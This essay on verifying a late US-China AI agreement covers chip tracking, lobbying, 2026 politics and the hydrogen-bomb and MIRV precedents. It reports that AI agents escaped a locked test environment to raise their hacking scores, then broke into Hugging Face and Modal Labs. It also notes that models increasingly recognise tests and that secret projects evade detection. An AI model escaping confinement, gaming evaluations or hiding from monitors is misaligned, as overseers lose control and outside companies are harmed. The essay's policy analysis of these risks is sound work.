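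AI-automated research threatens this advantage. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but if AI systems can do the research, it needs only chips. Suppose a project employs 500 people, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is over 99 percent, compared with 18 percent for a project with 20 employees. Real projects would choose loyal staff, whose decisions would not be independent, but a smaller staff would still make a report less likely.

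Automation also makes research easier to check at monitored sites. Scher points out that constantly monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring human researchers. If the systems run on declared chips, classifiers could scan everything they write. But automation makes research harder to find elsewhere, because copies of a capable model can run wherever someone has the files and enough chips.

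Scher suggests preventing the development of models that can do AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5 percent of their training data. Governments can't yet confirm that such a limit works, because no test can establish the most a model can do. If such models already exist when governments sign, the fallback is to keep their files from spreading, but he doubts that company security would stop a determined state.

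### How long a hidden project would need

Plan A doesn't depend on finding every chip. According to Alexander, it calculates that a government using the hidden 1.5 percent of chips to build the most dangerous military AI it could would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The agreement it recommends is meant to finish its work by about then.

How reassuring this is depends on how fast methods improve. Suppose a dangerous system needs one year's work from all the world's chips at the time of signing. A project with 1.5 percent of those chips would need about 67 years if methods didn't improve. If the compute requirement fell threefold a year, the project could wait less than four years and then do the work in one. For that wait to last ten years, the annual fall would have to slow to a factor of about 1.5. This calculation is much simpler than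 the planners' own, but it shows that they need a large slowdown in algorithmic progress as well as good chip records.

Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. In the discussion under the announcement of *AI 2040*, one reader argued that these don't go far enough, because researchers who remain free to publish might find an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reader wanted to restrict publication and place Chinese and American officials permanently in each other's laboratories. Another commenter objected that if somebody discovered a very efficient algorithm, both governments would know it and each could run it in secret. Whether the discovery was published or shared only between the two governments, they could no longer check the agreement.

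*Additional research for Plan A* describes its model of secret projects as a best guess, notes that team members had different intuitions about it, and acknowledges "substantial uncertainty". Alexander says an agreement that works without trust becomes impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware universities own, which he expects to take decades. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the planners ranks the risk of secret projects below the risk that the agreement breaks down. Better detection can discourage some breakdowns, but it can't stop a government from leaving openly.

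### Which options shrink

| Method | Readiness | Effect of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips through the supply chain | Ready, if governments open factories and sales records | Hurts, because more untracked chips are in use; early registration would limit the harm |
| Inspecting declared data centres | Ready for counting chips | Mixed; larger sites are easier to find, but accounts of their use must be more precise |
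| Location checks on chips | Needs better protection against tampering | Helps for new chips, does little for old ones |
| Re-running declared jobs | Needs a computer both sides can trust | Helps if development continues |
| Limits on connections between chips | Close to ready | Hurts, as training needs less communication |
| Monitoring devices in or beside chips | One to several years of serious work | Helps if someone pays for the work |
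| Reviewing training code and records | Partly ready; checks on data need research | Helps for declared sites, as automated review improves |
| Testing models for unexplained gains | Usable only as a warning sign | Mixed; tests may improve, but models recognise them more often |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready | Hurts, as AI replaces research staff |
| National intelligence | Ready | Hurts, as secret work needs fewer people and chips |

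The options for finding undeclared work are shrinking, because nearly every method of detecting a secret project relies on something the race is wearing away, such as complete sales records or the need for large clusters or many skilled people. Checks at declared sites can still improve, and the main obstacle is that governments have not yet built the best tools for them.

A late deal that limits what the largest data centres may train or deploy could be easier to verify than one signed today, if both governments fund the verification devices beforehand. A late ban on research would be harder to verify, and might become impossible to verify if AI systems replaced most researchers before governments had located the chips. A fixed cap on training would become easier to verify in some ways and harder in others, because inspectors would get better at watching known clusters while ever smaller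 unknown clusters became sufficient to break the cap.

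## Domestic interests in racing and in restraint

Even if a government could check every data centre in a rival country, it would still need support at home for an agreement. The fourth premise of the foreclosure argument is that racing makes this support harder to win, because it enlarges the groups that profit from the race until they can block any leader who wants to stop. AI companies did win several favours from Washington in 2026, but the race also created opponents of the companies, and some politicians changed sides within months.

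### How a race makes its own defenders

A small number of people gain a great deal from racing, while everyone shares the dangers. Suppose a pause would be worth $300 a year to each of 200 million adults and would cost 10,000 investors and executives $2 million a year each. The country would gain $60 billion a year and lose $20 billion, but the investors and executives would be more likely to lobby because each of them has far more at stake.

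An interest like this becomes policy in stages. A company earns money from the race and spends some of it on access to officials, who relax a rule or weaken one before it takes effect. Other firms then make plans that depend on the weaker rule, so they will also resist changes to it.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, got through most of these stages. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months for permission to sell an advanced chip, the H200, to China, and that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China, so the process stopped before the buyers came to depend on the chips.

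Companies that build models may have had similar success. PPC Land (2026) reports that a draft executive order in May would have given the government 90 days to review a powerful new model, and that the order President Trump signed gives it 30. Craig McDonogh, who runs an advisory firm, says Trump delayed signing the stricter version after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. This is one person's account, but Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order.

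Officials acquire their own stake in the race. A president who has promised to win it looks weak if he calls it off. Trump also regards the AI industry as an engine of the stock market, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. In November Huang resigned over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value within days. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to take him back, and they did so 11 days after he resigned. A treaty that stopped the largest training runs could also hurt shareholders, and a president who felt responsible for share prices would be reluctant to sign it.

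Military customers can punish restraint directly. The Pentagon banned Anthropic's model Claude after the company insisted on guarantees about how the armed forces would use it, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026).

These groups want different things. Nvidia would like to sell chips to both countries, while officials who want to beat China would rather China had fewer. A treaty that limited training but let companies keep buying chips to serve customers would cost Nvidia much less than a freeze on hardware, so it might divide the race's supporters.

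### Whether commercial networks outgrow the rules

The China Focus article, a student essay that was runner-up for a prize, claims that a rule on AI negotiated now will bind and that one negotiated in five years may not. It draws its evidence from trade. When Washington used tariffs to pull business out of China, it was dealing with some 50,000 exporters, and many firms found other routes. China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total imports kept rising as companies bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. Among Japanese multinationals in China, 81 percent took some step to reduce their exposure between 2012 and 2022, but only about a fifth decoupled. The essay argues that frontier AI still has only about two dozen important developers in the United States and China, and that a government can summon their chief executives by name.

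The comparison works best for rules about who may use a model. Chinese developers already sell access to their models in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and anyone can run an open-weight model privately, so these rules will become harder to enforce. The trend is less clear for rules about training. The five largest cloud companies have been increasing their share of the world's AI compute, so a government can still reach most of it through a few firms.

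Governments can also close some of these routes late. Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. It also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. These measures restrict only China, but a later agreement would need the same kind of record of chip locations.

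### Chinese interests and the two governments' objections

Much less is publicly known about how Chinese companies press their interests. Most of the leading developers have ties to the state, and several depend on it for money, so they are probably less able than American companies to block a policy the leadership wants.

The larger obstacle is the leadership's own goal of self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing, which China has pursued since 2020. The China Focus essay argues that American export controls convinced officials they could not rely on another power for anything critical to security. The idea of a China that refuses to bow to foreigners then made the policy popular. An official who has built a career on the policy would find it awkward to accept a limit that Washington proposed.

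Chinese companies also have conflicting interests. The American licences covered 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but Chinese chipmakers gain customers when Washington blocks such sales. A treaty that relaxed export controls in return for limits on training would therefore benefit companies like Tencent and Alibaba and hurt the chipmakers. Some people in China also have an interest in safety rules. According to China Focus, the government's output of national standards on AI safety in the first six months of 2025 equalled that of the three years before.

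Ordinary Chinese people may feel less need than Americans to press for restraint. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a KPMG survey in which 86 percent of Chinese respondents had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49 percent of Americans. But the Chinese respondents may have answered cautiously because their government punishes dissent.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI, and neither Washington nor Beijing welcomed the idea. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced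 chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop Chinese developers from copying American models by distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes.

Both objections are about relative position, so they don't rule out a limit that would weaken neither country's position against the other. But American politicians want a slowdown to preserve their country's lead, and Beijing objects to that lead.

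### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that its models need as they become more dangerous. In February 2026, the company removed its promise to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

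The promise to pause now applies only when a company has a large lead and would lose little by pausing. It does not apply in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. If two equally strong companies both adopted this rule, neither would pause.

This is strong evidence that competition weakens unilateral restraint, but weaker evidence about mutual restraint. In Gan's table, a player who pauses while the other advances gets 0.6, the lowest payoff. A company unwilling to accept that payoff may still support a rule that makes everyone stop, and many people in the industry took this position a few months later.

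### What the Hugging Face incident changed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. To get a higher score, the agents escaped from a locked test environment onto the internet and broke into at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

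On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems build other AI systems. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Their reason, as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

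In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face attack, a large group of agents had pursued a goal that nobody had set them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

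He also argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He wrote that current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a month's pause would allow more safety research today than it would have three years ago, provided researchers used the time well. That would be an advantage of a late agreement to weigh against its drawbacks.

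His plan has three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees and let them report whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

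Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a finished model reduces misuse but does nothing about accidents inside the company, where the July attack began. The companies' commercial plans had not changed either. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

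Later in September Amodei, Altman, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. It consists mainly of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, and leaves open the possibility of regulation. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

The incident therefore changed what company heads would say in public and helped persuade some of them to let outsiders in. It had less effect on Congress. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members had reached no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) reported that the only measure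 Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

### Voters and fast reversals

Most American voters favoured caution long before the attack. In July 2023, 72 percent preferred to slow AI development and 8 percent to speed it up, according to a poll published by Axios. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters told Fox News that they favoured a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, including about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans, and 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The polls asked different questions, so they can't show a trend, but they show that a large majority can favour caution for three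 years without getting a federal law.

Data centres gave that majority an issue to vote on in the midterm elections on 3 November. In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent of voters said the issue was crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called it a major factor. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included hard-line stances on data centres. Voters also decided 41 local measures on restricting data centres in ten states, and sided against the industry in all but one, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

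Some politicians changed position faster than voters did. In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". By 2026 he was promising to stop issuing permits for new data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that an advocacy group then found the state still issuing some, and that his opponent said the halt was "in name only". Abbott lost the election. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, yet the industry had failed to keep either candidate for governor openly on its side.

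This is good evidence against steady hardening, but most of these voters were not asking for restraint in AI itself. Many worry about power bills, jobs and their neighbourhoods. These concerns do overlap with concern about AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that a majority of voters think AI does more harm than good, and that this group opposed a data centre in their community. But a company can build in another state, and a government can reduce the anger by lowering bills. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the cost of supplying data centres with power. If that satisfies voters, the opposition could shrink without anyone having limited AI.

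CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in September, found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down and also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The United States could do both only if China slowed down too. The survey therefore suggests that Americans might support a mutual agreement more readily than a unilateral pause, provided the agreement kept their country ahead.

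### What makes a commitment binding

A promise binds when outsiders can see whether the promiser keeps it, breaking it would hurt the promiser, and the promiser can't simply withdraw it. By these standards, most of what happened in 2026 still amounted to nonbinding statements.

| Commitment | Who can cancel it | Penalty for breaking it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic | None in law | Anthropic withdrew it in February |
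| Evaluators inside companies | Each company | None in law | Anthropic has begun |
| White House accord | Each company | None in law | Six companies take part |
| Local data centre measures | Local voters or officials | Builders can lose permission | Most passed, but some only advise officials |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress and the president | Commerce could suspend a model | Before Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress and the president | Fines and up to 20 years in prison | In committee |

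Outside evaluators come closest among the voluntary measures because they can see inside the companies. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are giving them less access than promised, partly to protect intellectual property. So the conflict that Coe and Vaynman find between transparency and security also arises within a single country.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and slow the pace at the frontier. He still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but the company itself would make that judgment. thezvi wants him to say whether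 he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, which would show whether he objects only to stopping alone.

Several bills would go beyond voluntary promises. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican congressman introduced in June, before the Hugging Face attack. It would require audits and incident reports, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is much stricter. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), it would stop training runs above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had enough staff and written safety rules were in place.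 That threshold is ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft.

An American law binds only companies within American reach, so without a matching Chinese rule it would be a unilateral pause. It could still help a later agreement, because a treaty would need auditors, incident reports and legal thresholds anyway, and a promise that is already law at home is harder for the next president to drop.

For now the main obstacle to a binding law is the president. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If they all vote together, they need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Some Republicans already support slowing AI down, and a new group called Irreplaceable is campaigning to halt frontier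 development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director expects the opposition to regulation to collapse suddenly, though his job gives him a reason to say so. If it doesn't, federal limits on AI development will probably have to wait until Trump changes his mind or leaves office in January 2029.

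## Two missed chances: the hydrogen bomb and multiple-warhead missiles

An approaching change of president also mattered in 1952, when a panel advising the Truman administration wanted to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test. One member argued that the next president would have to live with the result and should have a say. The test went ahead four days before the election. In 1968 the United States began testing missiles that each carried several warheads, and critics again wanted both superpowers to stop before deploying them. Governments tried to limit both weapons years later, so the two cases show how much a second attempt can recover.

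### A pledge that needed no inspectors

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, which releases far more energy. When President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, nobody in the United States knew how to build one or whether it was possible.

In a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, examined what Truman's government had overlooked. In October 1949, a committee of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer told the government that it hoped the country could avoid developing the hydrogen bomb. Two members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors,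 because a country that got close would have to test its design and others could detect the explosion. The United States had just detected the first Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory.

According to Bundy, there is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to say more. The scientists kept their report secret, as the government had asked, while supporters of the bomb lobbied the Pentagon and sent Truman a 5,000-word brief. Oppenheimer opposed all development, so the conditional offer had no strong backer on either side. Truman decided in a seven-minute meeting. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when his advisers nodded, he said the United States had no choice.

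Bundy thinks Truman gave the right answer to the question his advisers put to him. In terms of Gan's game, they compared racing with a unilateral pause and never presented a mutual pause as an option.

### The proposal of 1952

Physicists found a workable design in 1951, and the government scheduled a test for 1 November 1952 at Enewetak, a Pacific atoll. In April 1952 the State Department appointed a panel of five disarmament consultants, chaired by Oppenheimer. Its members included Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the Second World War, and Allen Dulles of the CIA. Bundy became the panel's secretary.

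On 6 May, Bush suggested that the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union made the same promise, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). He offered this as an illustration, not as a firm proposal. The ban's main practical advantage was that Americans would learn whether Moscow kept its word without inspecting Soviet territory. John Ferguson, a State Department planner, objected that American policy put disclosure and verification first in any disarmament, and that a limit without inspectors would lead people to think inspection was unnecessary.

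The panel then developed the idea, and Bush took it to Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State. A written report followed around the start of September and gave several arguments for delay. An American test would prove that the weapon was possible and push the Soviet Union to work harder on its own. The debris might give Soviet scientists clues to the design. If both sides had hydrogen bombs, the West would be at a disadvantage, because it had more large targets and the Soviet Union could make better use of its scarce nuclear material in hydrogen bombs than in atomic ones. The panel thought the American lead in atomic bombs was big enough to make waiting safe.

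Bundy cites a later technical study by the physicist Herbert York that supports the last argument. York compared the tests the two countries actually carried out and concluded that even if the United States had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, it would have had time to build an equivalent weapon, and its atomic stockpile would have protected it meanwhile. If York is right, a breakout from the ban would have been visible and left enough time to respond, a condition that is hard to meet in AI. The ban would also have let both countries continue theoretical work, which made it easier to accept but would have left each closer to a bomb if the ban collapsed.

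### Why the test went ahead

Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's policy planning, made the main case against the panel. He expected the Soviet Union to use a ban to catch up and then break it. He doubted that the United States would always be able to detect a Soviet test from outside the country, and he was sure Moscow would refuse inspectors if they were needed. He also thought an American hydrogen bomb might frighten the Soviet Union into a disarmament agreement.

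The American lead was short. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, nine months after the American test, and dropped a true hydrogen bomb from an aircraft in November 1955. No disarmament agreement followed. But York knew the results of both programmes when he judged that waiting would have been safe, while Nitze had to guess how they would turn out.

The panel also had trouble being heard. A note of 5 September in the Truman Library (1952) shows its members still asking Acheson whether they should report at all, since a journalist might find out. Lay (1952), in *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons*, recorded that month that Truman wanted advice from the Secretaries of State and Defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, before any major decision on producing, deploying or using atomic weapons. In October Acheson and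 the Defense Secretary, Robert Lovett, dismissed the panel's proposal without Truman ever seeing it, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers.

Some officials considered a much shorter delay, perhaps two weeks, to keep the test away from the election. Truman did not want to order one, but he indicated that he would not mind if the scientists found a technical reason to wait. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission flew to the atoll to look for such a reason. The weather favoured the original date, and the test went ahead with a force of 10.4 megatons, about 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

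The programme's momentum closed this window. Bush had understood that the test was the last chance, but Acheson thought the programme's technical success and political support made it impossible to stop, and Bundy considers him "almost surely" correct. Failed diplomacy had added to that support. According to the State Department minutes, Bush noted at the May meeting that Soviet rejection of earlier American proposals had made the public more willing to pay for atomic weapons. Nitze worried that if Moscow did act to reduce tensions, the West might neglect its own rearmament.

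The wish to keep a lead also mattered, as Nitze's arguments show. Verification was the smallest obstacle, since both countries could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere. Whether Stalin would have agreed is disputed. Bundy found no sign that the Soviets hesitated about the bomb, but he also found no evidence that either government ever raised an alternative with the other.

### What was left to limit

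The device that exploded in 1952 weighed around 80 tons and was no use as a weapon. American planners expected to need about 18 months after a successful test to put hydrogen bombs into the stockpile, so an agreement could still have come before deployment. But it would have been harder to enforce than one made before the test. A country developing the bomb had to test it, and other countries could detect the explosion. Once it had a proven design, it could build copies in a closed factory without outsiders being able to tell.

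The Eisenhower administration studied a moratorium on tests in 1954 and decided against one. A British official suggested offering it anyway as propaganda, arguing that the Soviet Union was sure to refuse, but the Americans declined. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles also persuaded the French prime minister not to propose a moratorium at the United Nations. In February 1955, Eisenhower said that he saw nothing to gain from a ban on thermonuclear tests outside a wider disarmament deal.

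On 5 August 1963, nearly 11 years after the American explosion, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the first treaty limiting nuclear tests, after years of trying to agree on a complete ban (Burr and Montford, 2003). The Limited Test Ban Treaty stopped their tests in the air, in space and under water, which reduced radioactive fallout, but allowed them underground. By then, the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons. Later agreements limited the size of underground tests, the number of missile launchers and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, but the nuclear powers have never agreed to ban the hydrogen bomb itself.

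Delay also made a good test ban harder to verify. The ban that Fermi and Rabi had in mind needed no inspectors. In 1982 Bundy was still calling for a ban on all tests to slow the development of new weapons, but it would need inspections on each country's territory because underground tests are easier to hide. After three decades, the two sides were discussing a limit that would achieve much less, even with more intrusive verification.

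Bundy called the original idea a great opportunity that "may have been missed". He objected that nobody had explored the alternative, though he did not claim it would have worked and accepted that hydrogen bombs had some value as a deterrent. He was not a neutral historian, since he had worked for the panel and later became Oppenheimer's friend, but he also criticised Oppenheimer for choosing total opposition over a compromise that might have given the bomb's supporters the research they wanted. A review of his later book, also in The New York Review of Books, records the same judgement, that scientists who wanted no hydrogen bomb and officials who wanted one as soon as possible had both ignored the proposal to build it only if talks failed.

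### Why missiles had to be stopped in testing

Until the late 1960s, a long-range missile could attack only one target. A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, is one of several warheads on the same missile that can each go to a different target.

Missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) make striking first more attractive. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker that fires all 1,000 can destroy 500 silos and has nothing left, while its victim still has 500 missiles. If every missile has ten warheads, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep the other 800. Each side then has reason to fear losing all its missiles if it waits.

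The United States first tested two MIRVed missiles, the land-based Minuteman III and the submarine-based Poseidon, on 16 August 1968. The official reason for building them was that many warheads could overwhelm Soviet missile defences.

Critics wanted to ban flight tests because testing was the stage that outsiders could see. Radars and ships could track the warheads as they separated, and no military would rely on a system it had never flown. Once one side had tested enough, watching for tests would no longer show whether it was deploying multiple warheads. Satellites can count silos, but a Minuteman III with one warhead looks the same from above as one with three, so the Soviet Union could not have confirmed that the Americans were leaving the extra warheads off.

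For AI, the closest equivalent to a missile flight test is a large training run, because it is easier to detect than the finished model. But AI capability grows gradually, without a clear first test like a missile's, so governments might not know which run they needed to stop.

### Two offers that could not meet

Gerard Smith had worked on the 1954 decision not to propose a moratorium on hydrogen bomb tests. By 1969 he was the chief American negotiator in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and he pressed President Nixon to halt MIRV tests. Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican, campaigned for the same halt. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for his resolution urging Nixon to propose that both countries immediately suspend the deployment of new strategic weapons. The resolution had no legal force, and the tests continued.

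That month, both governments made proposals in Vienna. The United States offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, with inspectors at missile sites. The Soviet Union offered to ban their production and deployment, without inspectors, but to allow tests.

Each offer favored the side that made it. The Americans had been testing MIRVs for 20 months and the Soviet Union had not tested any, so the American proposal to ban tests would have left only the United States with the know-how. The Soviet proposal allowed tests, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up, and nobody could have checked its ban on production without entering factories. The American demand for inspectors also made a Soviet refusal almost certain, since Moscow had rejected foreign inspectors for more than twenty years. It is equally disputed whether Moscow would have accepted a simple test ban in 1968 or 1969,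 before the American lead became so large.

The first Minuteman IIIs entered service in June 1970, and in August the United States made a new offer that left MIRVs out. The 1972 accords froze the number of missile launchers, and the Soviet Union had more of them. American officials accepted this partly because MIRVs gave the United States more warheads. The accords also restricted missile defences so tightly that the original reason for MIRVs largely disappeared, but the programme continued, by then as the American answer to the larger Soviet force.

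The window for restraint on multiple-warhead missiles closed mainly because American officials chose to keep a lead they valued. Testing then made the loss lasting, because after 1970 no outside check could have shown that a missile did not carry multiple warheads. Momentum, the main cause in the hydrogen bomb case, also played a part.

The advantage lasted about five years. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and had begun deploying them by 1975. Its missiles were larger than the American ones, so they could carry more warheads. The 308 largest, which NATO called the SS-18, could each carry ten, or 3,080 in all. The 550 American Minuteman IIIs carried 1,650. By the late 1970s, many American strategists feared that Soviet missiles could destroy most of the American silos in one attack.

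In December 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had directed SALT policy as Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters that he wished he had thought through the consequences of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970. He did not say that a ban had been available. In 1983 he proposed that both countries move back towards missiles with a single warhead. That year a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft recommended building a small single-warhead missile, but the first President Bush cancelled it in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

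### How much the later agreements recovered

A 1968 ban on multiple-warhead missiles would not have required anyone to destroy anything, but negotiators in the 1970s were dealing with missiles that already existed or that both militaries had planned.

| Agreement | Limit on MIRVs for each side | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Vladivostok accord, November 1974 | 1,320 missiles with MIRVs | Became the basis for SALT II |
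| SALT II treaty, June 1979 | 1,200 missiles with MIRVs, at most 820 of them on land | The Senate never voted on it; the United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
| START II treaty, January 1993 | None on land; at most 1,750 warheads on submarine missiles | Never took effect |

The ceilings of the 1970s required neither side to give up much. The United States planned 550 Minuteman IIIs and 496 Poseidons, a total of 1,046, well below the ceiling of 1,320. In March 1977 President Carter proposed a limit of 550 MIRVed missiles on land, the number the United States already had, and Moscow refused. SALT II allowed 820, and the Soviet Union went on to deploy 818. The agreed limits usefully kept the forces from growing indefinitely, but they mostly wrote existing plans into a treaty.

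Negotiators also had to account for the nose cone, which hides how many warheads a missile carries. SALT II therefore counted every missile of a type that had ever been flight-tested with MIRVs as though it carried them. This made the ceiling verifiable without inspectors, but it gave countries little reason to remove the extra warheads from their missiles, because they would get no credit for doing so.

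START II went much further. It would have eliminated every land-based missile with more than one warhead, including the Russian SS-18s and the 50 American Peacekeepers, which also carried ten each. Each remaining Minuteman III would have kept one warhead. These terms were possible because, since 1970, the Cold War had ended and Moscow had come to accept the kind of inspection it once refused. Under an earlier treaty, signed in 1991, inspectors could visit a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

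The second attempt took more than 24 years to produce a signed treaty, and it required much more of Russia than a test ban would have. Russia relied mainly on land-based missiles. If it gave up its MIRVs, it would have to build hundreds of new single-warhead missiles to stay level with the United States, and it had little money. The Americans would keep MIRVs on their submarines, where they were strongest. In 1997 the two governments agreed to move the deadline from 2003 to the end of 2007 to spread the cost.

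The US Senate approved START II in January 1996 but never approved the 1997 extension. Russia's parliament approved the treaty only in April 2000, and made its approval depend on the extension and on the survival of the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The long delay had allowed a dispute over missile defences to end the deal.

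The United States then did much of its part without a treaty. It retired the last Peacekeeper in 2005. In 2010 the Obama administration decided to put a single warhead on each Minuteman III, and the Air Force finished the work in June 2014, almost 46 years after the first test. This recovered some of the stability a ban would have given, because a silo with one warhead is a less tempting target. But the Minuteman III can still carry three warheads, and the United States kept spares in storage, so a later president can reverse the decision.

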